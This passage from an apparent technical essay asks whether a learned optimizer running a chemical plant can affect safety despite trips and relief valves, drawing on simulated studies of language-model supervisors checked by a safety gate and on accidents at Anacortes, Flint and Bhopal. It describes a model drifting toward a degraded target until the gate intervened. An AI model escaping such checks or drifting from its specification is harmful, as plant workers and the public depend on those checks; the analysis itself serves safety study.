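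These counts don't measure accident risk, because too pure a product is not dangerous and a blocked proposal is not a trip. They show how a badly placed target can cause interventions regardless of what the supervisor does. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the specification and substituted the same value. People had chosen both numbers, so a defender of the bounding argument could fairly say that the optimizer's behavior was irrelevant in those cases. But an economic optimizer chooses its own targets, and it may well choose the limit if its instructions don't include a margin.

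Some of the interventions were useful. In 318 cases, the gate replaced a proposal that departed from the specification with the specification itself, and at the normal operating point the column held its purity at least as well as it did without the gate. As a remedy, Rosenthal prefers setting the target slightly inside the limit. A target of 98.9% would leave more room than the largest offset he measured, although he did not test this.

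Some of the remaining 56 interventions responded to a real misjudgment by the language model. After a disturbance, the model sometimes took the column's new, worse purity as its target and followed the column as it drifted away from the specification. At one operating point, this happened in 6 of 10 runs without the gate. The gate let the early steps through, as Alhazmi's checker did, because each looked harmless over the next 30 minutes. It intervened later and kept the error much smaller, but the column did not return to its specification within the hour. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs, which is a reason to examine the program even when there is a working safeguard.

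### From simulated trips to plant records

Neither simulation can provide a value for D in the formula. Alhazmi chose disturbances that would trip basic control, but one of them might occur in a real plant in a month or in ten years. He also left out sensor and valve faults, and gave the models' forecasting tool and the checker the exact state of the plant and the disturbance in progress, which no real plant could do. Both studies tested language models that were not trained to maximize profit, so they provide little evidence about how close to a limit a learned optimizer like the one at Yokkaichi would run. Because the simulated interlocks always worked, the studies also cannot show how often a bad decision would coincide with a failed trip.

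Plant records could answer these questions, but a search found no trip counts from before and after an optimizer was installed. The closest evidence is in Control Global's *MPC saves energy at oilseed processing plant*. A predictive controller let the plant run one unit at 150 °F instead of 160 °F, and the article says that running reliably at the lower temperature "prevents trips". It gives no numbers to support this, and the claim comes from an account of the project's success.

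To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the trip rate at the usual 5% significance level, a company that wanted to publish such a comparison would need about 24 trips before the change and an equally long period afterward. A single safety function with one demand in 50 years would take 1,200 years to produce 24 trips. A site with 100 such functions would take 12 years, and by then it would probably have changed much else besides the optimizer. A ninetyfold increase would show up within a year or two at the same site, so a record of few trips after installation can rule out an increase that large but not a doubling.

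Counting smaller excursions gives an owner an answer much sooner. In the example with the level trip at 90%, an average of 78% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the bell curve predicts that the level will rise past 84% about 1,200 times a year and past 87% about 100 times. If the control system's records show 400 crossings of 87%, the tail is heavier than the calculation assumed, and the trip will probably face more than three demands a year. An owner could make this check with ordinary plant data within the optimizer's first few months.

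## Harm that trips and relief valves are not set to stop

The example reactor could go ten years without a demand on its trip and still become unsafe. Suppose its steel wall is 12 mm thick when new and needs 8 mm to hold the design pressure of 16 bar with the usual safety factor. At 90 °C the contents corrode the wall by 0.1 mm a year, so the spare 4 mm should last 40 years, and inspectors measure the wall every ten. An optimizer finds that the reactor earns more at 95 °C, which its limits allow, but the wall corrodes five times as fast at that temperature. If the optimizer makes the change when the vessel is new, the wall is down to 7 mm at the first inspection. That is enough for only 14 bar, so the relief valve, still set to open at 16 bar, would open too late. Throughout those ten years the pressure has stayed at 10 bar and no alarm has sounded.

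Coverage means the range of hazards that a plant's trips and relief devices are meant to stop. A hazard gets a trip only if somebody has identified it, found a measurement that gives warning of it, and judged it serious enough to justify a safety function. Relief devices cover fewer hazards because they respond only to pressure. The reactor's trip and relief valve together let through one demand in 20,000, but that figure applies only to hazards that both cover. However reliable they are, they will not stop a hazard that neither covers.

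Engineers can address gaps in coverage with operating limits, a new hazard study or another trip. Some of these remedies work for every policy the optimizer could follow, which supports the claim that its behavior is irrelevant to safety. Others work only if somebody finds out how the optimizer is running the plant, so its behavior matters wherever engineers rely on them.

### Slow damage at Anacortes

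At about 12:30 a.m. on 2 April 2010, a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. Hydrogen and naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, escaped at more than 500 °F (260 °C) and caught fire. All seven workers nearby died of their injuries, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014).

The exchanger's relief valve was set to open at about 40 bar, and the pressure never reached that level. The valve opened correctly when investigators tested it afterward. The Board found that the exchanger had stayed within all its mechanical design limits that night. Its temperature had risen by about 75 °F in the last three minutes, but it had risen by a similar amount in the previous three startups.

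The cause was damage that had built up over years. At high temperature and pressure, hydrogen atoms enter steel and react with the carbon in it to form methane. The methane molecules are too large to escape, so pressure builds inside the metal and opens tiny fissures, which eventually join into cracks. An identical exchanger next to the one that burst had a crack running more than halfway around it and more than a third of the way through its wall.

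Refiners knew about hydrogen attack and used the Nelson curves as a limit for it. The curves, which George Nelson first drew in 1949 from industry experience, give the temperature below which each type of steel should be safe at a given hydrogen pressure. The Board estimated that some of the damaged steel at Anacortes had operated as much as 120 °F below the curve for carbon steel. One hotter section had at times operated above the curve but was undamaged, probably because of its stainless steel lining.

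These temperatures come from a computer model that had to assume how deposits had built up inside the exchangers, because nobody had installed thermometers between them. The figure of 120 °F is therefore uncertain. But the curve was probably wrong, because the Board also learned of at least eight other recent refinery incidents in which companies reported hydrogen attack below it. The version of the curve in use at the time lacked several data points for failures below it, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Preventive Maintenance* page.

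A trip set at the curve would not have prevented the accident, and the refinery's own reviews gave no reason to set one at a lower temperature. Specialists reviewed the unit for corrosion and similar damage four times between 1990 and 2008. They relied mainly on design temperatures and wrongly believed that the stainless lining covered the whole exchanger. The site's procedure required temperature measurements only for equipment within 25 °F of the curve, but without measurements nobody could tell which equipment that was. In 1995, when Shell owned the refinery, a team assessed process changes that could raise the hydrogen pressure in the exchangers but did not consider hydrogen attack. The teams that did later hazard studies assumed that corrosion leaks were "not credible" in equipment covered by the inspection program, but nobody ever inspected these exchangers for hydrogen attack.

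No learned optimizer was involved, but the damage depended on temperature and hydrogen pressure, which are the sort of variables an optimizer changes. Shell's specialists wrote in 1999 that running older units up to the hydrogen-attack limits was often economically attractive. The American Petroleum Institute, which publishes the curves that set these limits, warned in 2008 that its guidance had become less conservative as companies pushed equipment to the limits for economic reasons. The same economics would drive an optimizer constrained by the curves toward the limits.

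One remedy is a better limit on the use of carbon steel. The Board proposed that refiners stop using it above 400 °F where the hydrogen pressure exceeds 50 psi (about 3.4 bar), and recommended high-chromium steels, which resist hydrogen attack much better. Changing the steel greatly reduces the hazard whatever the optimizer does, so it supports the claim that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety. A temperature limit also supports it, if the limit is right and something other than the optimizer enforces it.

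The limit at Anacortes was wrong, though, and a company has no reason to tighten a limit it believes is safe. It can, however, compare the temperatures its equipment actually runs at with the ones its inspectors assumed. For the example reactor, the comparison would show an actual temperature of 95 °C and an assumed one of 90 °C, and an engineer who knew how corrosion varies with temperature would call for a wall measurement within a few years instead of ten. This comparison is an examination of the optimizer's behavior, even though it doesn't require looking inside the neural network.

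Better control can also reduce slow damage. Deposits raised the temperature of the Anacortes exchangers. Tesoro's replacement exchangers have extra instruments and an advanced control system meant to minimize deposits.

### Lead in drinking water

Some harm comes from substances in a plant's product that build up in the people who use it, such as lead in drinking water. Most of the lead enters from pipes and plumbing after the water leaves the treatment plant, so an instrument at the plant outlet would show almost none.

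Until April 2014, Flint, Michigan, bought water from Detroit that contained an additive that coats pipes to prevent corrosion. The city then began treating river water for its nearly 100,000 residents to save money, without any corrosion control. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force's *Final Report* (2016) describes the river as a highly corrosive source.

Flint tested tap water for lead in two six-month rounds. Federal rules require action if the 90th percentile, the level that nine out of ten samples do not exceed, is above 15 parts per billion (ppb). The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018) reports that Flint's results were 6 ppb and then 11 ppb. In August and September 2015, a private researcher found 43 homes above 15 ppb, including seven above 100 and one above 1,000. *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes*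 reports a 90th percentile of 26.8 ppb from Virginia Tech's sampling that August. The city's figures were probably too low partly because it had no accurate record of which homes had lead pipes, so it could not test the places most at risk.

The lead reached children. In *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, Kennedy, Yard and colleagues (2016) found that the share with elevated blood lead rose from 3.1% in the year before the switch to 5.0% in the following eight months, according to a summary in The Hospitalist.

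People made the decisions in Flint, and the state agency in charge had misread the federal rule, but an optimizer could cause the same harm more slowly. Suppose one controls the dose of corrosion inhibitor at a city waterworks, and its objective is to minimize spending on chemicals while keeping measurements at the outlet normal. The usual dose is 1 mg per liter, and a trip at 0.2 mg is meant to catch a failed dosing pump. The optimizer tries 0.9 mg, then 0.8, and after some months settles at 0.3. Each step saves money, and chlorine, acidity and cloudiness at the outlet stay in range throughout. The first warning comes from tap samples, which American water systems take every six months, every year or every three years.

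Even if a trip could detect the lead, it would have no good way to respond. Shutting off a city's water creates other dangers, and restoring the inhibitor works slowly. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October 2015, but its pipes were so damaged that lead did not fall below the federal action level until late 2016.

Adding the legal limit to the optimizer's training would only partly solve the problem, because a limit on the 90th percentile doesn't restrict lead levels in the worst tenth of homes. In a city with 40,000 homes, nearly 4,000 could have 1,000 ppb of lead in their water while the optimizer satisfied its constraint.

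A minimum dose works much better. Federal rules already require states to set ranges or minimums for the operating conditions of a waterworks' corrosion control. The waterworks could install a separate pump that always adds 0.8 mg per liter and let the optimizer control only whether to add more. If 0.8 mg per liter is enough, no policy can cause this harm by underdosing, and we can know that without studying the optimizer.

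Whether 0.8 mg is enough depends on how corrosive the water is. If the optimizer also chooses how much river water to mix with lake water, a minimum based on lake water may be too low. Engineers can set the minimum for the most corrosive mixture possible, which keeps the optimizer's behavior irrelevant to this hazard but gives up some of the savings. To keep those savings, they have to check which mixtures the optimizer uses.

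### A trip that works but acts too late

A trip can also act too late to stop the hazard it was installed for. For example, a vessel that receives gas continuously might have a pressure limit of 38 bar and a trip that acts at 30 bar. The transmitter, logic unit and shutoff valve together need 10 seconds to stop the feed. If the outlet blocks and the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second, it reaches 35 bar before the feed stops. If it rises by 1 bar a second, it reaches 40 bar, which is 2 bar over the limit, even though every part of the trip has worked as specified.

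The trip is fast enough only if

rate of rise × response time < margin

so the fastest rise it can handle is just under 8/10 = 0.8 bar a second.

Higher throughput can push the rate past that. For an ideal gas at constant temperature in a vessel with a blocked outlet, the rate of rise is

dp/dt = ṅRT/V

where ṅ is the amount of gas entering per second, R the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and V the volume of the vessel. Doubling the feed doubles the rate. If the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second at today's throughput, the trip becomes too slow once the optimizer has raised throughput by 60%.

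| Throughput | Rate of rise (bar per second) | Rise in 10 seconds (bar) | Time available to stop the feed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5 | 5 | 16 |
| 40% higher | 0.7 | 7 | 11.4 |
| 60% higher | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Doubled | 1.0 | 10 | 8 |

The last column shows that risk increases well before the 60% point. Suppose the shutoff valve should close in 8 seconds, and the transmitter and logic unit take another 2. If the valve becomes sluggish and takes 13 seconds, the total of 15 is still fast enough at today's throughput but too slow with 40% more feed. Slow closing was the main fault in SINTEF's records of shutdown valves. The trip's probability of failure on demand therefore depends partly on how fast the optimizer runs the plant, even if the hardware never changes.

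Chemical reactions make the problem worse, because they usually speed up as they get hotter. Suppose the pressure is rising by 0.5 bar a second when it reaches the trip limit, and the rate doubles every 5 seconds after that. Over 10 seconds the rise is

∫₀¹⁰ 0.5 × 2^(t/5) dt ≈ 10.8 bar

and the trip fails from the same starting rate that it handled easily with gas. A relief valve sized for the old throughput may be too small as well.

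Defenders of the bounding argument have a strong case here. Lowering the trip limit to 26 bar gives a margin of 12 bar, enough for a rise of 1 bar a second. A faster valve would also help, as would an orifice plate, a disc with a hole that restricts the flow in the feed pipe. Engineers can choose among these changes without knowing anything about the optimizer. The proof behind the bounding argument already assumes that the trip is fast enough at full throughput.

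It can be hard to tell whether designers used the fastest possible rise or only the fastest they expected. If operators have never fed the gas vessel at more than 70% of what the pipe can carry, a trip designed around that experience has a flaw that hasn't yet caused harm. An optimizer rewarded for throughput could feed the vessel faster and expose the flaw within a week. An engineer can check the gas vessel's trip with one calculation from the pipe size and supply pressure. Checking a reactor's trip takes more work because the engineer must also account for unreacted feed.

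### Modes and combinations that nobody studied

Plants are more dangerous when they are not running steadily. According to guidance quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 60 to 75% of major incidents in continuous processes between 1970 and 1989 happened in "non-routine" modes such as startup and shutdown. If those plants spent 5% of their time in such modes, a major incident was roughly 30 to 60 times as likely in an hour of non-routine operation as in an hour of steady running. The data are old and 5% is a guess, but the difference would be large for almost any plausible figure. The same guidance warns that initial hazard studies of continuous processes often consider only normal operation.

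The Anacortes exchanger burst during non-routine work. Deposits built up so quickly that workers had to clean the exchangers about every six months. The exchangers were arranged in two parallel banks of three, and workers cleaned one bank while the other ran so that the whole unit didn't have to shut down. The exchangers often leaked when operators brought a cleaned bank back into service, and the valves were hard to move. A supervisor therefore called in extra people, and seven workers were present for a job that the written procedure assigned to one. The 1996 hazard study did not cover the cleaning operations.

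An optimizer might schedule cleaning every three months because the furnace fuel saved would cover the cost. That would double the number of startups without breaking any operating limit. Tesoro's replacement has only one bank, so the whole unit has to shut down for cleaning, and no policy can schedule cleaning for one bank while another runs beside it anymore.

Unstudied combinations can also arise in steady operation. If an optimizer has 20 setpoints and each can be low, normal or high, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. A hazard study that takes one deviation at a time covers 40 of them. Another 760 have two deviations, and 9,120 have three. A team of specialists can work through the 40 and perhaps some of the 760, but the optimizer can try any combination its limits permit and will select those that score well on its objective.

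Two deviations can be unsafe together in the example reactor even if each is safe alone. With the lower temperature limit raised to 87 °C, the pressure rises by at most 1.6 bar after a trip at normal feed, which is within the 2 bar margin. Suppose the optimizer may also raise the feed by 40%, and that the pressure rise increases in proportion. At the higher feed, the rise is 0.56 bar at 90 °C but 2.24 bar at 87 °C, which takes the pressure past 16 bar even though the trip has worked. Each setpoint is within its own limit, and someone studying each deviation separately would have approved both.

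Koelemij thinks the control system as a whole should check whether an action is valid for the plant's current operating mode and whether the data behind it are recent enough. A fixed limit on each setpoint doesn't check either of these things.

One reply is to confine the optimizer to conditions that a hazard study has covered. Engineers could switch it off during startups and replace the separate limits on each variable with a joint one, such as a higher minimum temperature when the feed is high. If equipment independent of the optimizer enforces these restrictions, they hold for every policy it might learn. That supports the claim that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety, at least for the hazards the study found. But the optimizer can't use profitable conditions outside the studied region until somebody has studied them.

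A team could also repeat the hazard study once the optimizer is running, but the optimizer's behavior would still matter to safety, because the team would need to know where the optimizer has taken the plant. Repeating the study achieves little on its own. Teams at Anacortes revisited the 1996 study in 2001 and 2006 without changing its analysis of hydrogen attack. In February 2010, 38 days before the explosion, a new team went through the unit line by line and did not identify hydrogen attack as a hazard to the part that burst. They still made the assumption about corrosion leaks and had no temperature measurements from inside the bank. A repeat study would have a better chance of finding such a hazard if the team started from a record of the conditions in which the plant had actually run.

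### How much major-accident risk is outside coverage

A search found no study that sorts major accidents by whether a trip or relief device was there to stop them. The closest data come from insurers. *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) reviewed 100 major losses over 20 years at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites. Failures of mechanical integrity, in which equipment gives way from problems such as corrosion or cracking, made up 43% of them, according to Electronic Specifier's *Onshore energy report calls for improved risk surveys*. According to Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry*, the share is 65% in plants more than 30 years old, whereas operational failures cause most losses in a plant's first ten years.

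Trips and relief valves probably could not have prevented many of the losses from failed equipment, since a corroded pipe can burst at normal pressure. But the 43% of losses that came from failed equipment are only roughly the ones these devices could not prevent. A trip might have prevented some of the 43%, for instance by shutting down a pump before its vibration broke a seal. The other 57% probably include losses from hazards that had no trip, such as an operator opening the wrong drain valve. Insurers also choose which losses to include by cost, so an accident that killed several people but did little damage may not appear.

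Even when trips are effective, a large share of the remaining accidents can come from causes they don't cover. Suppose covered causes burst the example reactor once in a million years, and slow damage bursts it once in 100,000 years. Ten out of eleven bursts then come from slow damage, mostly because the trip and the relief valve prevent nearly all the bursts that covered causes would otherwise produce. Making both devices perfect would prevent only one burst in eleven. An optimizer that doubled the rate of slow damage would nearly double the total, from 11 to 21 bursts per million years.

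Existing accident reports could provide a much better estimate. Students at Purdue University (2024) sorted 331 incidents by root cause, including 101 that the Chemical Safety Board investigated, and Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, reviewed 140 major losses from a 25-year period. Researchers could check whether any trip or relief device was meant to stop each accident, and whether the plant crossed that device's limit early enough for it to work. They would also have to judge whether different setpoints, throughput or composition would have made the accident less likely. Anacortes would count as an accident that no such device covered and that depended on operating conditions. A leak from a bolt that a mechanic forgot to tighten would usually be uncovered too, but an optimizer could have done little about it.

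An accident counts against the claim that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety only if the trips and relief valves were not set to stop it and it depended on operating conditions. If 20 out of 100 randomly chosen accidents met both criteria, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 13 to 29%, which is precise enough to tell whether the problem is marginal or central. Two people should classify each case separately, because it takes judgment to decide what a different temperature would have changed. The count would still leave out most harm like Flint's, because insurers' lists for oil, gas and petrochemicals do not include waterworks, and exposure that builds up over eighteen months is rarely reported as an accident.

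## How people weaken protection layers over time

The example reactor's trip failure probability of 0.005 is calculated for a trip that technicians test every year and nobody ever switches off. Half a percent of a year is 44 hours, so switching the trip off for 44 hours a year would double the chance that it is unavailable when needed.

A bypass usually begins for a good reason, such as replacing a transmitter without stopping production. If the spare part arrives late and the shift changes, the bypass can stay in place for a month. That raises the trip's average failure probability for the year to about 0.087, seventeen times the design figure. Technicians can also leave a device disabled without knowing it, as they did with a high-level switch at the Buncefield fuel depot in England before the explosion there in 2005.

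People change trip settings because trips are expensive. After a few shutdowns that seemed unnecessary, someone proposes raising the reactor's trip setting from 14 to 15 bar, reasoning that the vessel can withstand 16. But unreacted feed still raises the pressure after a trip, and more so in a cooler reactor. The 14 bar trip could keep the pressure within the vessel's limit at reactor temperatures as low as 86 °C, while the 15 bar trip fails below 88.5 °C. The optimizer is still allowed to choose 87 °C, because engineers set its lower temperature limit for the old trip.

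A manager who postpones a proof test seldom sees any consequence. If the trip breaks once in 100 years on average, about 99 out of 100 annual tests find nothing. But testing every three years instead of every year raises the probability that the trip fails when needed to 0.015, which is SIL 1. Some of the stuck relief valves at Savannah River had been overdue for a test.

False alarms make operators less likely to respond to real ones. Suppose a drifting transmitter sets off the 12 bar alarm twice a month, while the cooling pump really stops once in ten years. Operators then hear 240 false alarms for every real one and reasonably come to assume that the alarm means a bad transmitter. If they start missing half the real alarms instead of a tenth, there will be five times as many demands on the trip.

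Owners sometimes also take a safeguard out of service to save energy, or to avoid paying for a repair when the plant is struggling financially.

These effects multiply. With a two-week bypass every year, a test every two years and operators who miss half the alarms, the trip's failure probability is about 0.048 and the estimate for a cooling failure becomes

0.1 per year × 0.5 × 0.048 × 0.01 = 0.000024 per year

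or one burst in about 42,000 years instead of two million. Nobody at the plant would be likely to notice. The trip faces a demand only once in 20 years, and it still works 95% of the time.

### Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, the Danish researcher whose idea of drift Leveson took up, thought that this kind of decline was the normal result of people doing their jobs. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as movement within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the operation is no longer safe if it crosses the third. People keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push these variations toward lower cost and workers drift toward less effort, so work moves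 away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

Layered protection makes the third boundary hard to see. When one layer is missing, nothing happens because the others are still there. How much that layer matters also depends on the state of the others, which other people maintain. For these reasons, Rasmussen expected layered defenses "to degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates.

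Suppose a burst reactor would cost $1 billion. Testing the trip every two years instead of every year adds one burst from cooling failures every two million years, an expected loss of $500 a year. That is probably less than the cost of the test. But if polymer has plugged the relief valve's inlet, the expected loss from testing less often rises to $50,000 a year. Neither the manager who postpones the test nor the crew that maintains the relief valve knows about both the postponed test and the plugged inlet.

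Rasmussen supports the model with court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl, the chemical explosion at Flixborough and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. He attributes these accidents to migration under cost pressure rather than to independent failures that happened to coincide. At Zeebrugge, people in separate departments each made sensible savings on loading, scheduling and docking, and none of them could see the combined effect. This evidence is limited because every case ended in disaster, and courts don't write reports on plants that faced the same pressure and kept testing their valves. A World Bank workshop in 1989 described organizations that had learned to operate safely close to the boundary, so the drift is not inevitable.

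He expected people to use up any extra margin, and safety campaigns to work only while somebody kept them going. His preferred remedy was for companies to identify the boundary and make it visible to the people working near it. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than requiring a large margin that erodes unpredictably. An optimizer with explicit limits fits that advice better than an operator with a vague sense of caution, provided the limits are right.

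### Feeling protected

Adding protection may change how people behave. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that posting more guards at nuclear facilities could increase the risks those guards were supposed to reduce. The designer Don Norman summarizes the reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004): the added protection may share a weakness with the old, people check less carefully when they know others are checking too, and people who feel safer take more risks. In his example of risk-taking, operators of a machine with a second limit detector become willing to run past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem. He adds that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat safeguards, because they see getting the job done as certain and an accident as only possible.

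Sagan wrote about guards, but his point may also apply to equipment, because the people who test a shutoff valve might slack off when there is a relief valve behind it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought the same issues arose almost anywhere managers decide how many people to assign to safety-critical tasks.

Direct evidence for the risk-taking part is weaker. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guarded facility and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In a conference version, Ghaffarzadegan reports that risk-taking alone did not reduce security below its starting level. Managers in the simulation added risky facilities when they felt safe and hired guards when they didn't, which kept security near its target but left little margin for other problems.

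That result depends on feedback that the reactor lacks. The simulated managers notice a change in security after about six months, but a plant's managers may not learn for decades that a trip has become less reliable, so they act on what they believe about it. A second shutoff channel makes the reactor's trip about 18 times less likely to fail, but someone who forgets shared causes of failure would expect a factor of 150. If that person then allows 150 times as many demands on the trip, the risk becomes about eight times what it was before the second channel was added. Someone who judged the improvement correctly and allowed 18 times as many demands would return the risk to its original level.

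The belief that an optimizer cannot affect safety could do similar damage. An owner who believes this has little reason to ask why the 12 bar alarm sounded, or why the reactor has been running two degrees cooler since spring. People also ask such questions and find that a transmitter reads low or that a trip failed to act.

The bounding argument could also be a reason to test the trip more. If safety depends entirely on the trip, the money saved by not studying the neural network should go into testing the trip, and a plant that did this might well be safer. But the saving doesn't automatically lead to extra testing, and the cost pressure Rasmussen described also acts on the testing budget.

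### Bhopal

Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, owned a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant made and stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of MIC. The reaction heated the tank until the relief valve opened, and toxic gas spread over the city for about two hours. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) gives the state government's count of 3,787 deaths. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024) cites 15,248 deaths, from a 2006 Indian government affidavit.

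The table combines these two accounts with Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of the company's first investigation.

| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0 °C, where it reacts slowly | Off since June; the MIC was at 15 to 20 °C |
| High-temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected, because it rang constantly once the refrigeration was off |
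| Spare tank | Take the contents of a tank in trouble | Already held about a tonne |
| Relief valve | Keep the tank from bursting | Opened, and the tank survived |
| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October, when MIC production stopped; partly restarted during the release |
| Flare | Burn the gas that passed the scrubber | Out of service; workers had removed a corroded pipe and not replaced it |
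| Water curtain | Absorb escaping gas | Reached about 10 m, while the gas came out at about 30 m |

Efforts to save money explain much of the weakened protection at Bhopal. The pesticide cost four times as much to make there as in the United States, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development says a cost-cutting program in 1983 led to layoffs, less maintenance, fewer inspections and the missing refrigeration. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) says the refrigeration had been moved to another area of the plant. These accounts could both be true. Managers intended to close the plant by the end of 1984. Production had already stopped, so running the scrubber must have seemed wasteful, although the tank was still full.

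The decline continued after a May 1982 audit, in which engineers from the American parent found many deficiencies, including a potential for toxic releases from the MIC storage area. A year later, the subsidiary reported in its action plan that the problems had been corrected or were being corrected.

*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) traces a less obvious decline that began with leaking pumps, in which each step solved an immediate problem. The designers had allowed cheap carbon steel in the tank's vent lines because a constant flow of dry nitrogen would keep them from rusting. When the transfer pumps proved unreliable, staff began using nitrogen pressure to push the MIC out of the tank. To do this they had to close the vent valve, which stopped the nitrogen flow through the lines. Moist air got in and the steel rusted. Rust turns MIC into a solid that clogs valves, so workers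 began washing the lines with water, even though water had to be kept out of the tank.

The new transfer method also got staff used to pressures higher than the tank's original operating pressure, which was barely above atmospheric. When the pressure rose by about 0.6 bar in 40 minutes around the change of shift, the operator thought it was normal and missed the warning.

The company and its critics agree on most of the table but disagree about how the water got in. Union Carbide's first report considered whether it came from pipe washing or from an accidental or deliberate connection to the nitrogen line. The company's consultants later concluded that a saboteur had connected a hose directly to the tank. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research blamed negligence, including the needless storage of so much MIC. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the Indian government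 was suing the company. The government also kept outside investigators away from the site and from witnesses. Bloch thinks that workers were trying to wash the clogged vent valve just above the tank and that the single valve protecting the tank leaked. Fiona Macleod, writing in the 2024 Loss Prevention Bulletin, finds this convincing but concedes that nobody may ever know the exact route.

The disagreement about design matters more for the question of erosion. The 1985 summary of the company's report attributes the scale of the disaster to "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures." The French ministry considers the scrubber too small for such a release even in perfect order. Macleod doubts that the scrubber would have handled the release and doesn't know whether the flare would have. If they are right, good maintenance of those two devices might not have prevented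 the disaster. The case for erosion is strongest for the refrigeration and the alarm. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page by campaigners for the victims, quotes the company's own report as saying that a colder tank would have slowed the reaction and considerably extended the time available.

### What an optimizer adds

An optimizer that cannot change a trip setting can still give people a reason to change it. In the earlier example of the level trip at 90%, an optimizer that kept the vessel fuller raised demands from one in 31 years to about three a year. Each trip interrupts production, and the plant manager can easily avoid these interruptions by moving the trip from 90% to 93%. By the same bell curve, that brings demands back to one in 31 years. It also cuts the free space above the trip limit from 10% of the vessel to 7%, so at any given inflow there is 30% less time before the vessel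 overflows. The setting would have changed because of the optimizer's behavior, even though an inspector would find no path from the optimizer to the trip logic.

Optimization can also show how much money a safeguard costs. Engineers can run the reactor's simulator with the lower temperature limit at 87 °C and again at 86 °C, then compare the profits. If the difference is $2,000 a day, managers have a precise figure for the limit's cost but no comparably precise estimate of the harm it prevents.

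An optimizer can just as easily have the opposite effect. If the same optimizer had steadied the level without raising the average, ordinary fluctuation would practically never have triggered the trip, and nobody would have had a reason to move it. The language models in Alhazmi's simulated plant mostly reduced trips, and fewer unnecessary trips and false alarms should mean fewer bypasses and more attention to the remaining alarms. A long quiet period also carries some risk, because people can easily stop testing a trip that hasn't acted in fifteen years. On balance, steadier operation probably protects the trip unless the owner uses the extra margin to increase production, in which case it probably endangers the trip.

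### Management failure and its remedies

People weakened the safeguards at the Bhopal plant under ordinary commercial pressure, with no learned optimizer involved. This is good evidence for the view that such erosion is a management failure and can happen under any controller. Someone who accepts this view would fix the management without changing the neural network.

The reply assigns responsibility correctly, but it doesn't make the optimizer irrelevant. The neglected trip from the start of this section is nearly ten times as likely as a well-maintained one to fail on each extra demand. An owner who can't be sure of the maintenance therefore has more reason to care how many demands the optimizer causes.

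Most of the remedies do not involve the optimizer. A bypass permit names the person who approved the bypass, the time it expires and what protects the plant meanwhile. On the reactor, that protection might be an operator watching the pressure with a hand on the feed shutoff. Control of changes means somebody reviews a new trip setting or way of working before it starts. Bloch and Vaughen want such reviews to ask which other safeguards depend on the thing being changed. Asking that at Bhopal would have connected the leaking pumps to the rusting vent lines.

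"It's no use writing procedures if they can't be followed," Macleod writes. Procedures at Bhopal already required a written plan and a physical barrier in the pipe before anyone washed a line with water, but the cutbacks had left no maintenance crew on shift to insert the barrier.

IEC 61511 requires comparing the real demand rate with the assumed one, which involves examining the optimizer's behavior. The comparison can mislead if it counts trips, because a bypassed trip never acts and so appears to have had no demands. Counting how often the pressure passes 14 bar, whether or not the trip responds, avoids this problem. An owner could also restrict the optimizer whenever the trip is bypassed or overdue for a test, for example by holding the reactor at 90 °C and normal feed. Equipment outside the optimizer would have to enforce the restriction.

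### Records that would settle the matter

Bhopal shows how far protection can decay, but one plant in its last month of operation can't show how common the decay is or whether optimizers speed it up. For that, a plant would have to record, for every safety function:

- when each bypass began and ended, and why
- when each proof test was due, when it took place, and the result of the first attempt
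- every change to a trip setting, with the reason
- every alarm, whether it was genuine, and what the operator did
- every crossing of the trip limit, including those during a bypass
- which version of the optimizer was running, and within what limits

Bypasses are more common than trips, so their records would show a change much sooner. If a site sets 200 bypasses a year and they occur independently, comparing the year before the optimizer was installed with the year after would give an 80% chance of detecting a 30% increase. Units without an optimizer would serve as a control for site-wide changes in staffing or budget.

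Bypass hours, overdue tests and changed settings could be compared between units where the optimizer had increased the number of trips and other units. If they rose mainly on the first group, the optimizer's behavior would be one of the causes of erosion. If they changed similarly on both, erosion would be a management problem to which the optimizer adds little. Testing whether it does harm to believe the optimizer is irrelevant to safety would require comparing sites that review their optimizers for safety with sites that have stopped, using the same records from before the decision at each site.

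## Accidents in which the last protection layers failed

Plants rarely publish their test and bypass records, but investigators can read them after a major accident. Official reports on four accidents show in detail how a last layer of protection can fail. In all four, people were hurt even though the last layer was installed and nominally in service, unlike at Bhopal, where staff had switched off or dismantled several safeguards.

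### Buncefield: a test that disabled the switch

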